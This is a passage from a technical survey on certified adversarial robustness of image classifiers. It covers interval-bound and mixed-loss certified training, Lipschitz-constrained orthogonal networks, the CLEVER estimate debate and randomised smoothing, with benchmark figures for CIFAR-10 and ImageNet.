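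On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same penalty cut unstable units from 666 to 54 and raised the proved share from 7.09% to 20.27%, but it lowered clean accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%. The network trained with the penalty had 26.78% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. The verifier found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, and its results place that network's true robust accuracy between 20.27% and 22.74%. For the network trained without the penalty, the range is 7.09% to 31.28%, so the penalty may have made the network less robust while making its robustness easier to prove.

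### Training on interval bounds

Certified training in its purest form minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss. Given the lower bounds B_i on the differences between the correct class's score and each other score, the bound loss is

L_ver = log(1 + Σ over i ≠ y of exp(−B_i))

The true worst loss in the ball is at least PGD's loss and at most L_ver. In the earlier two-unit example, where the margin is 3.5 − h1 − h2, the interval bound is −0.5, which gives L_ver = 0.97 with two classes. When L_ver is below 0.69, the bound is positive and the image is certified.

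Suppose both hidden units in the example have a threshold b, so that h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − b) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − b). Each unit's upper limit falls from 2 to 2 − b, and the interval bound on the margin becomes −0.5 + 2b. Gradient descent on this loss can certify the image by raising b above 0.25, but it can also continue to b = 2, where both units are off throughout the ball and the network no longer responds to the input. Something similar happens in real networks. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 26.2% of the ReLUs were on in Müller and colleagues' interval-trained network, compared with 36.5% in their adversarially trained one. This smaller share of active units is consistent with the low clean accuracy of interval-trained networks.

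Training on the full radius from the start is hard because interval widths multiply from layer to layer. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers widen a box by a factor of 10 to 100. If seven such layers each widen it tenfold and the six ReLU layers between them each halve it, an input half-width of 8/255 grows to about 4,900 at the output. Output margins are normally a few units, so the loss then depends almost entirely on the width of the bounds.

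Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by increasing ε gradually from zero. As Kaulen and colleagues describe the method, the increase took hundreds of epochs, and the loss was

κ · L(clean image) + (1 − κ) · L_ver

with κ falling from 1 to 0 over the same period. The network thus learns to classify before it has to keep its bounds narrow. A later special initialisation keeps the widths from exploding at the start and shortens the ramp. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, adds that batch normalisation (rescaling each layer's values by their mean and spread) before every ReLU improves interval training, and that the later interval-based methods it covers all adopt it.

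CROWN-IBP tightens the bound with a moderate amount of extra computation. It uses intervals for the hidden layers and runs CROWN's backward substitution only from the output, so computation grows linearly with depth rather than quadratically, as it does in full CROWN. During the ramp, training can move gradually from these bounds to plain intervals. In the CIFAR-10 results that Müller and colleagues collected, CROWN-IBP had higher certified accuracy than interval training at 2/255 (53.97% against 52.85%) but lower at 8/255 (33.38% against 34.97%).

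### Small boxes and mixed losses

SABR propagates intervals through only a small part of the ball. It first uses PGD to find a point with high loss. It then places a box of radius λε around that point, shifting the centre if necessary to keep the box inside the ball, and computes the interval loss for the box. For example, with ε = 8 levels and λ = 0.1, if PGD moves a colour value from 100 to 108, the interval for that value is centred at 107.2 and runs from 106.4 to 108. At λ = 1 the method is interval training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

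SABR's loss on a small box does not bound the worst-case loss over the whole ball, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. But it interferes less with learning than the interval loss does. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the weight gradient of the interval loss had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with that of the clean loss. For SABR with λ = 0.05, the similarity was 0.81. SABR reached 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for interval training. At 8/255, certified accuracy barely rose, from 34.97% to 35.13%, while clean accuracy rose from 48.94% to 52.38%.

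This approach leaves more work to the verifier. As Müller and colleagues reduced λ, the number of images that intervals alone could certify fell quickly. A branch-and-bound verifier at first certified more images because the networks were more accurate, but below some λ it could no longer complete enough proofs. Intervals are therefore useful in training even when they are too loose for the final certificate.

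MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced, mixes the attack loss and the bound loss directly:

L = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_ver

The weight α controls how strongly training narrows the interval bounds. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives interval training. Values in between mix L_adv, which underestimates the true worst loss, with L_ver, which overestimates it, so the result can come close to the true worst loss but is not a bound on it. Even a small α can matter, because L_ver may be far larger than L_adv. If L_adv is 0.5 and L_ver is 50, then α = 0.01 gives a loss of about 1.0, half of it from the bounds.

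Melis and colleagues varied α from 0.0005 to 0.05 in a closely related loss on TinyImageNet. As α decreased, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose steadily. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the bounds had too little influence. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP also runs its attack over a larger ball than the one it will certify, which gives finer control over the balance.

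### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that a tighter bound gives a worse loss to train on, even though it penalises the network for fewer impossible outputs. They trained small convolutional networks on five kinds of bound and certified each network with the bound used to train it. The tightness score summarises how much each bound can certify, across all radii, on one ordinarily trained MNIST network. Fast-Lin and CROWN are the linear bounds described earlier, and hBox uses intervals for unstable units but treats everything else exactly.

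| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, no move to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory |

The cause has to lie in the optimisation, at least for hBox. Because hBox is never looser than intervals, it can certify any weights that intervals can, so a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with it. Jovanović and colleagues identified two properties that hinder gradient descent.

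CROWN's bounds jump as the weights change. Take the score 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is a trainable weight between −1 and 1. The true minimum is always 1, and interval bounds give exactly 1. CROWN also gives 1 while w is at most 0. Just above 0, its lower line for the ReLU output h switches from h ≥ 0 to h ≥ x + w, and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1, and following the gradient to raise it would increase w all the way to 1, although decreasing w to 0 would also restore the bound to 1. hBox has similar jumps where units become stable.

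Fast-Lin's bounds have no jumps, but they depend on the weights in a very complicated way. The slope of each line, u/(u − l), depends on earlier weights, and these ratios multiply through the layers. As a function of a shift in the first layer's weights, the bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can reach 18 million in the worst case for a network with four weight layers of 100 units. Interval bounds stay piecewise linear in the same shift at any depth.

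To isolate the effect of the jumps, Jovanović and colleagues loosened interval bounds on MNIST. In one version they loosened them by a constant amount, and in others by an amount that jumped as the weights changed. The versions with jumps all had tighter bounds than the constant one. With few jumps, they trained slightly better, reaching 81.8% certified accuracy against 80.0%. With a thousand times as many jumps, certified accuracy fell to 57.0%, and with somewhat looser bounds it fell to 11.3%, about chance level. Enough jumps can therefore ruin training by themselves. The test does not measure how much of CROWN's deficit comes from its own jumps.

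If a rough loss is the problem, smoothing it should help tight bounds most. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replaced the loss with its average over small random weight changes, which removes jumps and makes local minima shallower. Their first method estimates the gradient from loss values alone. With a three-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it raised certified accuracy from 36.72% to 38.95% for DeepPoly bounds but lowered it from 37.69% to 34.09% for intervals. This reversal supports the explanation. However, the method explores only a few weight directions at a time and starts from an adversarially trained network, and either could also explain the drop for intervals. At 8/255, DeepPoly again beat intervals under smoothing, 22.19% to 21.75%, but interval training without smoothing beat both, with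 25.72%.

A method that needs less compute averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights. On a five-layer network at 2/255, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%, compared with 53.81% for a carefully tuned MTL-IBP. Plain intervals reached only 45.36% on this network, so DeepPoly's tighter bound did better even without smoothing. Balauca and colleagues certified every network with the same branch-and-bound verifier, so the choice of training bound did not put any network at a disadvantage during certification. They found that the paradox is strong at large radii but can disappear at small ones, where the heavy regularisation from intervals does more harm than good. They do not know whether roughness fully explains the paradox, and DeepPoly still needs too much compute for the seven-layer networks that achieve the best results.

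### Results and fair comparison in 2026

The 2026 verification competition included six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues give their accuracies on 10,000 test images each, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
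| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Because of the timeouts, the results don't show which of the first two networks is more robust. The narrower one's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wide one's is between 60.28% and 74.61%. At 8/255, little is left undecided.

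Melis and colleagues tried to improve the attack half of the mixture through distillation. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher adversarially, then trains a student of the same design with

L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · L_ver

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the teacher and student networks give identical class probabilities. With ordinary labels, the attack loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. A teacher that gives two classes 90% and 10% sets a definite target, a score difference of log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that such targets make the loss smoother.

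AD-CERT certified 65.08% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. The best earlier figures that Melis and colleagues list for ReLU networks are 64.60% and 35.52%, both from CC-DIST, which trains the student to imitate the teacher's hidden features. The improvement is small, and at 8/255 it is only slightly larger than the difference between runs, since a second set of AD-CERT runs with the same settings certified 65.20% and 35.60%. The comparison can also depend heavily on the choice of teacher and settings. When Melis and colleagues reran CC-DIST with their own, its result at 2/255 fell to 59.80%.

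Kaulen and colleagues argue against ranking methods by a single setting each, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They instead compare each method's Pareto front, the set of settings at which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. To find these settings, they tuned all the training settings together with an automatic search, run within a fixed limit and guided by a verifier that needs little compute. The search often beat published results, which means earlier work had tuned those methods poorly. SABR was generally best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high. Recent progress looked much smaller than the original papers had claimed, especially at larger radii.

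The figures for MTL-IBP fit this account. In the *CTBENCH* results that Melis and colleagues quote, it had 78.82% clean and 64.41% certified accuracy at 2/255. The competition's network, trained with the same method and also seven layers deep but narrower, reached 83.54% and 66.04%. Both figures are higher than AD-CERT's, although the verification setup may explain part of the certified gain. At 8/255, well-tuned interval training already gave 35.28% certified accuracy. Newer methods have raised certified accuracy by about half a point and clean accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

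### The gap between robust and certified accuracy

The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28%, more than twice AD-CERT's certified 35.84%. But the record network has hundreds of millions of parameters and learned from hundreds of millions of synthetic images, whereas AD-CERT used a seven-layer network and the 50,000 original images. Melis and colleagues' teacher makes it possible to divide up the 39.4 points between the two figures, because it shares the student's design and its dataset:

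- The teacher kept 41.99% under AutoAttack, 33.3 points below the record. These points reflect differences in size, data and training recipe, and have nothing to do with certification.
- The student kept 36.69% under the same attack. The 5.3 points between teacher and student are real fragility, since AutoAttack produced the adversarial examples.
- The verifier certified 35.84%, so only the last 0.9 points could come from unfinished proofs. Some of those images may have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

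Loose proofs are therefore now a minor cause of low certified accuracy at this radius for networks trained to be certified. Results for the competition's narrower network confirm this. It classified 57.19% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved it robust on 35.49% and timed out on 1.34%. The other correctly classified images, about 20% of the total, have adversarial examples.

By contrast, better verification could in principle greatly raise the certified accuracy of an adversarially trained network such as the teacher, without changing its weights. The same was true of Xiao and colleagues' first MNIST network, for which 77 of 100 images were still undecided after an hour of verification each.

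It is less clear why training for certification makes a network more fragile. It does not always do so, since on MNIST at 0.3 the student resisted AutoAttack slightly better than its teacher, by 94.64% to 93.83%. A lack of suitable functions does not explain it either, because Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Baader and colleagues that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The more likely cause is the pressure to keep intervals narrow, which discourages units whose effects would cancel and so rules out many robust solutions that a tighter bound could certify. Widening the network has not helped so far at 8/255, where the competition's wide network had slightly lower certified accuracy than the narrow one.

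A different architecture has helped more. SortNet, a network without ReLUs, has the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list at 8/255, at 40.39%, with 54.84% clean accuracy. Its design prevents any score from changing by more than the largest change to a pixel value.

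## Certificates from Lipschitz constants

Each of SortNet's scores can change by at most the largest pixel change, so its margin can shrink by at most twice that amount. An ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than half the margin therefore cannot alter the prediction. This proof needs only a limit on how fast the scores can change, without any search or bounds on hidden units. The limit is a Lipschitz constant, the quantity in the law of robustness. Most Lipschitz certificates use the ℓ2 norm.

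### From margin to radius

Let f(x) be the list of all class scores. The network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which every pair of inputs satisfies

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂

A perturbation of length r then moves the list of scores by at most Lr. It does the most harm by lowering the correct score and raising one wrong score by equal amounts. Each can move by at most Lr/√2, because the squares of the two changes add up to no more than (Lr)². The margin falls by at most √2·Lr, so the prediction cannot change if

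r < m(x) / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 1.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is about 1.06, twice the usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10. An overestimate of L also gives a valid certificate, but with a smaller radius. L is the same for every input, so it has to be computed only once. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that each certificate then takes one forward pass.

### Why layer-by-layer bounds are loose

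Computing L exactly is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to get. A weight matrix stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. A ReLU never increases a distance, so multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives an upper bound on L. If six layers each have norm 2, the product is 64, and a margin of 1.5 certifies a radius of only about 0.017.

The product of the layers' norms equals the true Lipschitz constant only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

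In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) found that the layers' Lipschitz constants multiplied to about 10 million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. When they searched for the steepest slope near each test image, the slopes they found averaged 96. The product is so much larger partly because the layers' directions of greatest stretch don't line up, and partly because it bounds the slope over the whole input space.

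However, even a tighter bound would give an ordinary network only a small certified radius. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, so no valid certified radius could be larger than that. On the same image, a network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

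Adversarially trained networks are flatter near images, but large layer norms do not raise the training loss as long as their effects cancel inside the training balls, so there is no reason to expect the product of the norms to be small.

### Layers that preserve distance

The product becomes useful if every layer has norm 1. The simplest method is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. But the smaller singular values then fall below 1, and if six layers each halve a component of the signal, it shrinks to 1/64 of its original size. The training gradient weakens too. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies Lipschitz limits to object detection, therefore keeps all singular values close to 1.

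An orthogonal matrix has every singular value equal to 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. Stacking such matrices loses nothing, and the product bound is exact for them. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build one from an unrestricted matrix V with fewer columns than rows:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

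The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, call it P, projects a vector onto the space spanned by V's columns. W reverses that part of the vector and leaves the rest alone, like a mirror. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so P² = P and

WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I

which is the definition of an orthogonal matrix. For V = (1, 2), written as a column, W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It sends (1, 0) to (0.6, −0.8), which also has length 1. Gradient descent can change V freely, because W stays orthogonal as long as V's columns are independent.

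Making a convolution's small kernel orthogonal does not make the whole operation orthogonal, so Lai and colleagues apply a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. They use the formula above for each matrix, then transform back. Some earlier orthogonal layers relied on approximations that stop after a few steps, so they can slightly exceed the Lipschitz limit.

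The ReLU activation function satisfies the limit but erases negative values. Many Lipschitz networks instead use the MaxMin activation function, which puts each pair of values in descending order. Because MaxMin only reorders values, it preserves the vector's length.

### Training on the margin

A network with L = 1 can still have margins close to zero, and its certificates are then valid but useless. Leino and colleagues' method, GloRo, adds an extra class that means "cannot certify". If j is the predicted class, the extra score is

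max over i ≠ j of f_i(x) + √2 · L · ε

This is the best competing score plus the most by which a perturbation of length ε could close the gap. If the extra class does not win, the prediction is certified. (Leino and colleagues also give a version with a separate constant for each pair of classes, which can be tighter.)

The earlier picture scores 4.0 for cat and 3.1 for dog, with ε = 0.5. At L = 1 the extra class scores 3.81, so the cat prediction is certified. At L = 2 it scores 4.51, which is higher than cat, so the prediction is not certified. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy, and the extra class is never the correct label, so the network has to raise the margin relative to L. Multiplying the final weights by ten does not help, because the margin and L both grow tenfold.

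GloRo computes the product of the layers' norms during training and uses a loss that reduces it, without requiring orthogonal layers. On CIFAR-10, the final Lipschitz bound was 15.8. A search found slopes as high as 11.0, so the bound was at most 44% too high. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14, GloRo certified 58.4% of test images, and 69.2% were still classified correctly under a PGD attack. The best earlier deterministic method in the comparison certified 51.3%, although it used tighter bounds computed separately around each image. GloRo certified the entire test set in 0.4 seconds.

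Leino and colleagues proved that a single constant for all inputs need not certify less than local constants do. If local constants certify a finite set of images for one network, some other classifier certifies the same images with its global constant. That classifier's score grows at a constant rate with distance from the boundary, so it is equally steep everywhere. The theorem does not show that training can find such a classifier.

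### Scaling up

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces the computation for orthogonal layers enough to use them in networks with billions of parameters. It updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation instead of using the matrix formula. Because the rotations are small, a few terms of a series approximate them well, and a correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

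They also replace convolutions with shifts, which move some channels of the image by one pixel. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Orthogonal matrices before and after each shift mix the channels.

These are the CIFAR-10 results, with BRONet as the name of Lai and colleagues' network. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius:

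| Network | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

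Without synthetic images, the larger LipNeXt had lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. With synthetic images, the largest LipNeXt beat BRONet by 5.5 points in accuracy on clean images but only 1.3 points in certified accuracy at radius 108/255.

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and 2 million synthetic images, had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy. A second LipNeXt, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, 8 points above the earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison. Even a radius of 1 is small for a 224 × 224 image. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the pixels, changes each colour value by about two-thirds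 of a level.

### What the constraint costs

Leino and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with ordinary training, which gave 85.7% clean accuracy, and with GloRo, which gave 77.0%. Size and synthetic data can recover much of this loss on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt reaches 92.7%. But on ImageNet, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is still almost 22 points below the 78.8% of the adversarially trained record holder.

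A small Lipschitz constant L limits how large the margins can be. If two images of different classes are a distance d apart and L = 1, their margins can total at most √2·d. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as margins grow on images that are already safe, so training can use up capacity that other images need. Lai and colleagues therefore multiply each image's loss by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after a margin adjustment and β is a setting. This factor shrinks as the margin grows. On ImageNet, this loss alone raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%, and clean accuracy by half a percentage point.

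The constraint also rules out standard attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They cite proofs that some networks with L = 1 can approximate any function with that constant, at least with a single output, so a lack of suitable functions is a less likely cause.

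### Why ℓ2 suits the method better than ℓ∞

Leino and colleagues found that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a loose bound on the network's constant in ℓ∞. In that norm, a matrix stretches distances by up to its largest row sum of absolute values. The orthogonal matrix with rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) has a row sum of 1.41, yet applying it twice returns the original vector. For ten such layers, the product is 32 but the true constant is 1. Among square matrices, only those that reorder the coordinates and flip signs preserve every ℓ∞ length, so restricting layers to them would leave almost nothing to learn. SortNet avoids the problem by using units designed for ℓ∞ instead of ordinary matrix layers.

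An ℓ2 certificate also covers the small ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the ℓ2 ball. For CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √3,072 (about 55). LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 therefore also holds for ℓ∞ perturbations of just under 2/255. The seven-layer MTL-IBP network in the 2026 competition reached 66.04% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, with far fewer parameters and training aimed at that norm. Covering the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, four times the largest in the table.

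### Why an estimated constant is not a certificate

All these certificates fail if the value used for L is too low. GloRo computes spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly applies a matrix to a vector and approaches the norm from below. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, starting from a vector with equal coordinates gives a first estimate of 1.58 instead of 2. The same error in each of six layers would make the certified radius about four times too large. Leino and colleagues therefore require the iteration to converge before certification. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above, and they report that a formal analysis by Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code.

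CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, relies on an estimate by design. It works as follows for a wrong class i:

1. Draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R around the image.
2. At each point, compute the norm of the gradient of f_y − f_i, and keep the largest value in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these 500 maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
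4. Divide the score difference at the image by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

The method is fast enough for large ImageNet networks, and the score was usually smaller than the perturbations that attacks needed. But for up to 25% of images in one test on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, an attack found an adversarial example inside the radius that the score suggested was safe. Weng and colleagues note that the score exceeded the size of the attack's perturbation by a fairly small amount, but any such case means that the score can't guarantee robustness.

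Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He considered a network that first rounds its input to 255 steps per unit. The rounding barely affects predictions but makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, which is a form of gradient masking. CLEVER therefore gives the network the highest possible score, even though the network may be very fragile.

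A staircase function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theory behind CLEVER does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very steep, narrow ramps, which have a finite constant. If the function has a single input and the ramps cover a millionth of its range, there is a 60% chance that all 512,000 sampled points miss them. He added that rounding inside a computer can have a similar effect, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

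In their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues said that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network processes its input. These designers can compute gradients as if the rounding were absent, as Athalye and colleagues did against thermometer encoding. Weng's team tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. For the most likely wrong class, the average CLEVER score was 0.142 with no input transformation, 0.102 with colours reduced to 3 bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking no longer inflated it. They also argued that CLEVER avoids saturated outputs by using the network's raw scores, and that sampling many points would probably escape small regions with masked gradients.

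The reply's fix for the staircase works only because the user knows the staircase is there. Goodfellow had already accepted that someone aware of the problem could remove it. His concern about unnoticed failures remains, because a user cannot tell from a good score whether the sampled points missed a steep region.

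## Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy with the network and takes the majority vote. This reduces robustness to a probability, which random samples can bound, unlike the maximum slope that CLEVER estimates. For example, if 90,000 of 100,000 random trials succeed, we can calculate a lower limit on the true success rate that has only a small, known chance of being wrong.

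Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size or design because it needs no bounds on hidden units or on the norms of layers. But its certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the original network, and it holds only with a stated confidence.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be any classifier, here called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give when normally distributed noise η, with standard deviation σ, changes every colour value independently:

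g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, then no perturbation of ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes the answer of g. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler radius is also valid:

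R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The proof for two classes looks for the worst possible base classifier. An attack δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ, while the regions that f assigns to each class stay where they are. The move multiplies the probability density at a point z by

exp((δ·(z − x) − ½‖δ‖²) / σ²)

This factor depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The winning class therefore loses the most if it occupies the points where the factor is lowest, which are all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For the class to have probability p_A at x, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Moving the centre towards it lowers the probability to

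Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the vote from 90% to 61% at worst, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 50%.

A linear base classifier reaches this worst case exactly, so the vote share alone cannot justify a larger radius. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave another proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, which connects the result to Lipschitz certificates. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The noise therefore limits steepness, which LipNeXt does through the design of its layers.

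### Certifying one image

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower limit on the class's true probability that is too high with a chance of at most α = 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

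The new copies matter because a class that wins a batch tends to look more popular in that batch than it really is.

With σ = 0.5, 90,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower limit of 0.897 on the class's probability and a radius of 0.63. The same vote share among 100 copies gives a limit of about 0.78 and a radius of 0.38. The radius is limited even when the vote is unanimous. A class with true probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so the lower limit is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9. Ten times as many votes would raise the radius only to about 2.2. For any σ, the largest radius is about 3.8σ with 100,000 votes and 3.2σ with 10,000.

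The error rate of 0.001 applies to each image separately, so 10,000 runs could produce up to ten false certificates on average. The theorem also describes a vote over infinitely many copies, whereas a deployed system uses a finite number. On ImageNet, each prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also try to make the system abstain, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius may leave the vote close to 50%. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can undermine it, as they can with exact verifiers.

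### Making the network accurate under noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the network usually classifies noisy images correctly. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, it typically changes each colour value by tens of levels and has an ℓ2 length of about 14, while the largest certifiable radius is below 1. A network trained only on clean images has had no exposure to such noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images with the same σ.

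Salman and colleagues added adversarial training, aimed at the vote. Let F_y(z) be the probability that the network gives the correct class y on a noisy image z. Their attack, SmoothAdv, looks for the perturbed image x′ that maximises

−log E[F_y(x′ + η)]

An earlier attack maximised E[−log F_y(x′ + η)] instead, with the logarithm inside the average, and worked poorly. A two-class example shows why. Suppose one perturbation lowers the correct class's probability to 45% on every noisy copy, which reverses the vote. Another lowers it to one in a million on a fifth of the copies and leaves it at 99% on the rest, so the correct class still wins 80% of the votes. The earlier objective is 0.80 for the first perturbation and 2.77 for the second, so maximising it selects the harmless one. SmoothAdv's objective is 0.80 for the first and 0.23 for the second, so maximising it selects the one that reverses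 the vote.

During training, SmoothAdv estimates the average from one to eight noisy copies. The network then learns from noisy versions of the adversarial image. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably smaller certified radii because it prepares the network for a different task.

Denoised smoothing, a method from 2020, removes the noise before classification. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they train on noisy images of the form

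√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise

where t is the step and α_t (unrelated to the error rate α) decreases as the noise grows. To use such a model for smoothing, one picks the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √α_t and asks the model for its estimate of the clean image.

Denoising each image with a single estimate from the diffusion model worked better than the usual sequence of steps, which adds fresh noise each time and tends to introduce details that belong to another class. A deterministic sequence, which adds no fresh noise, worked better still. With a wide ResNet at σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it required 35 runs of the diffusion model per image instead of one.

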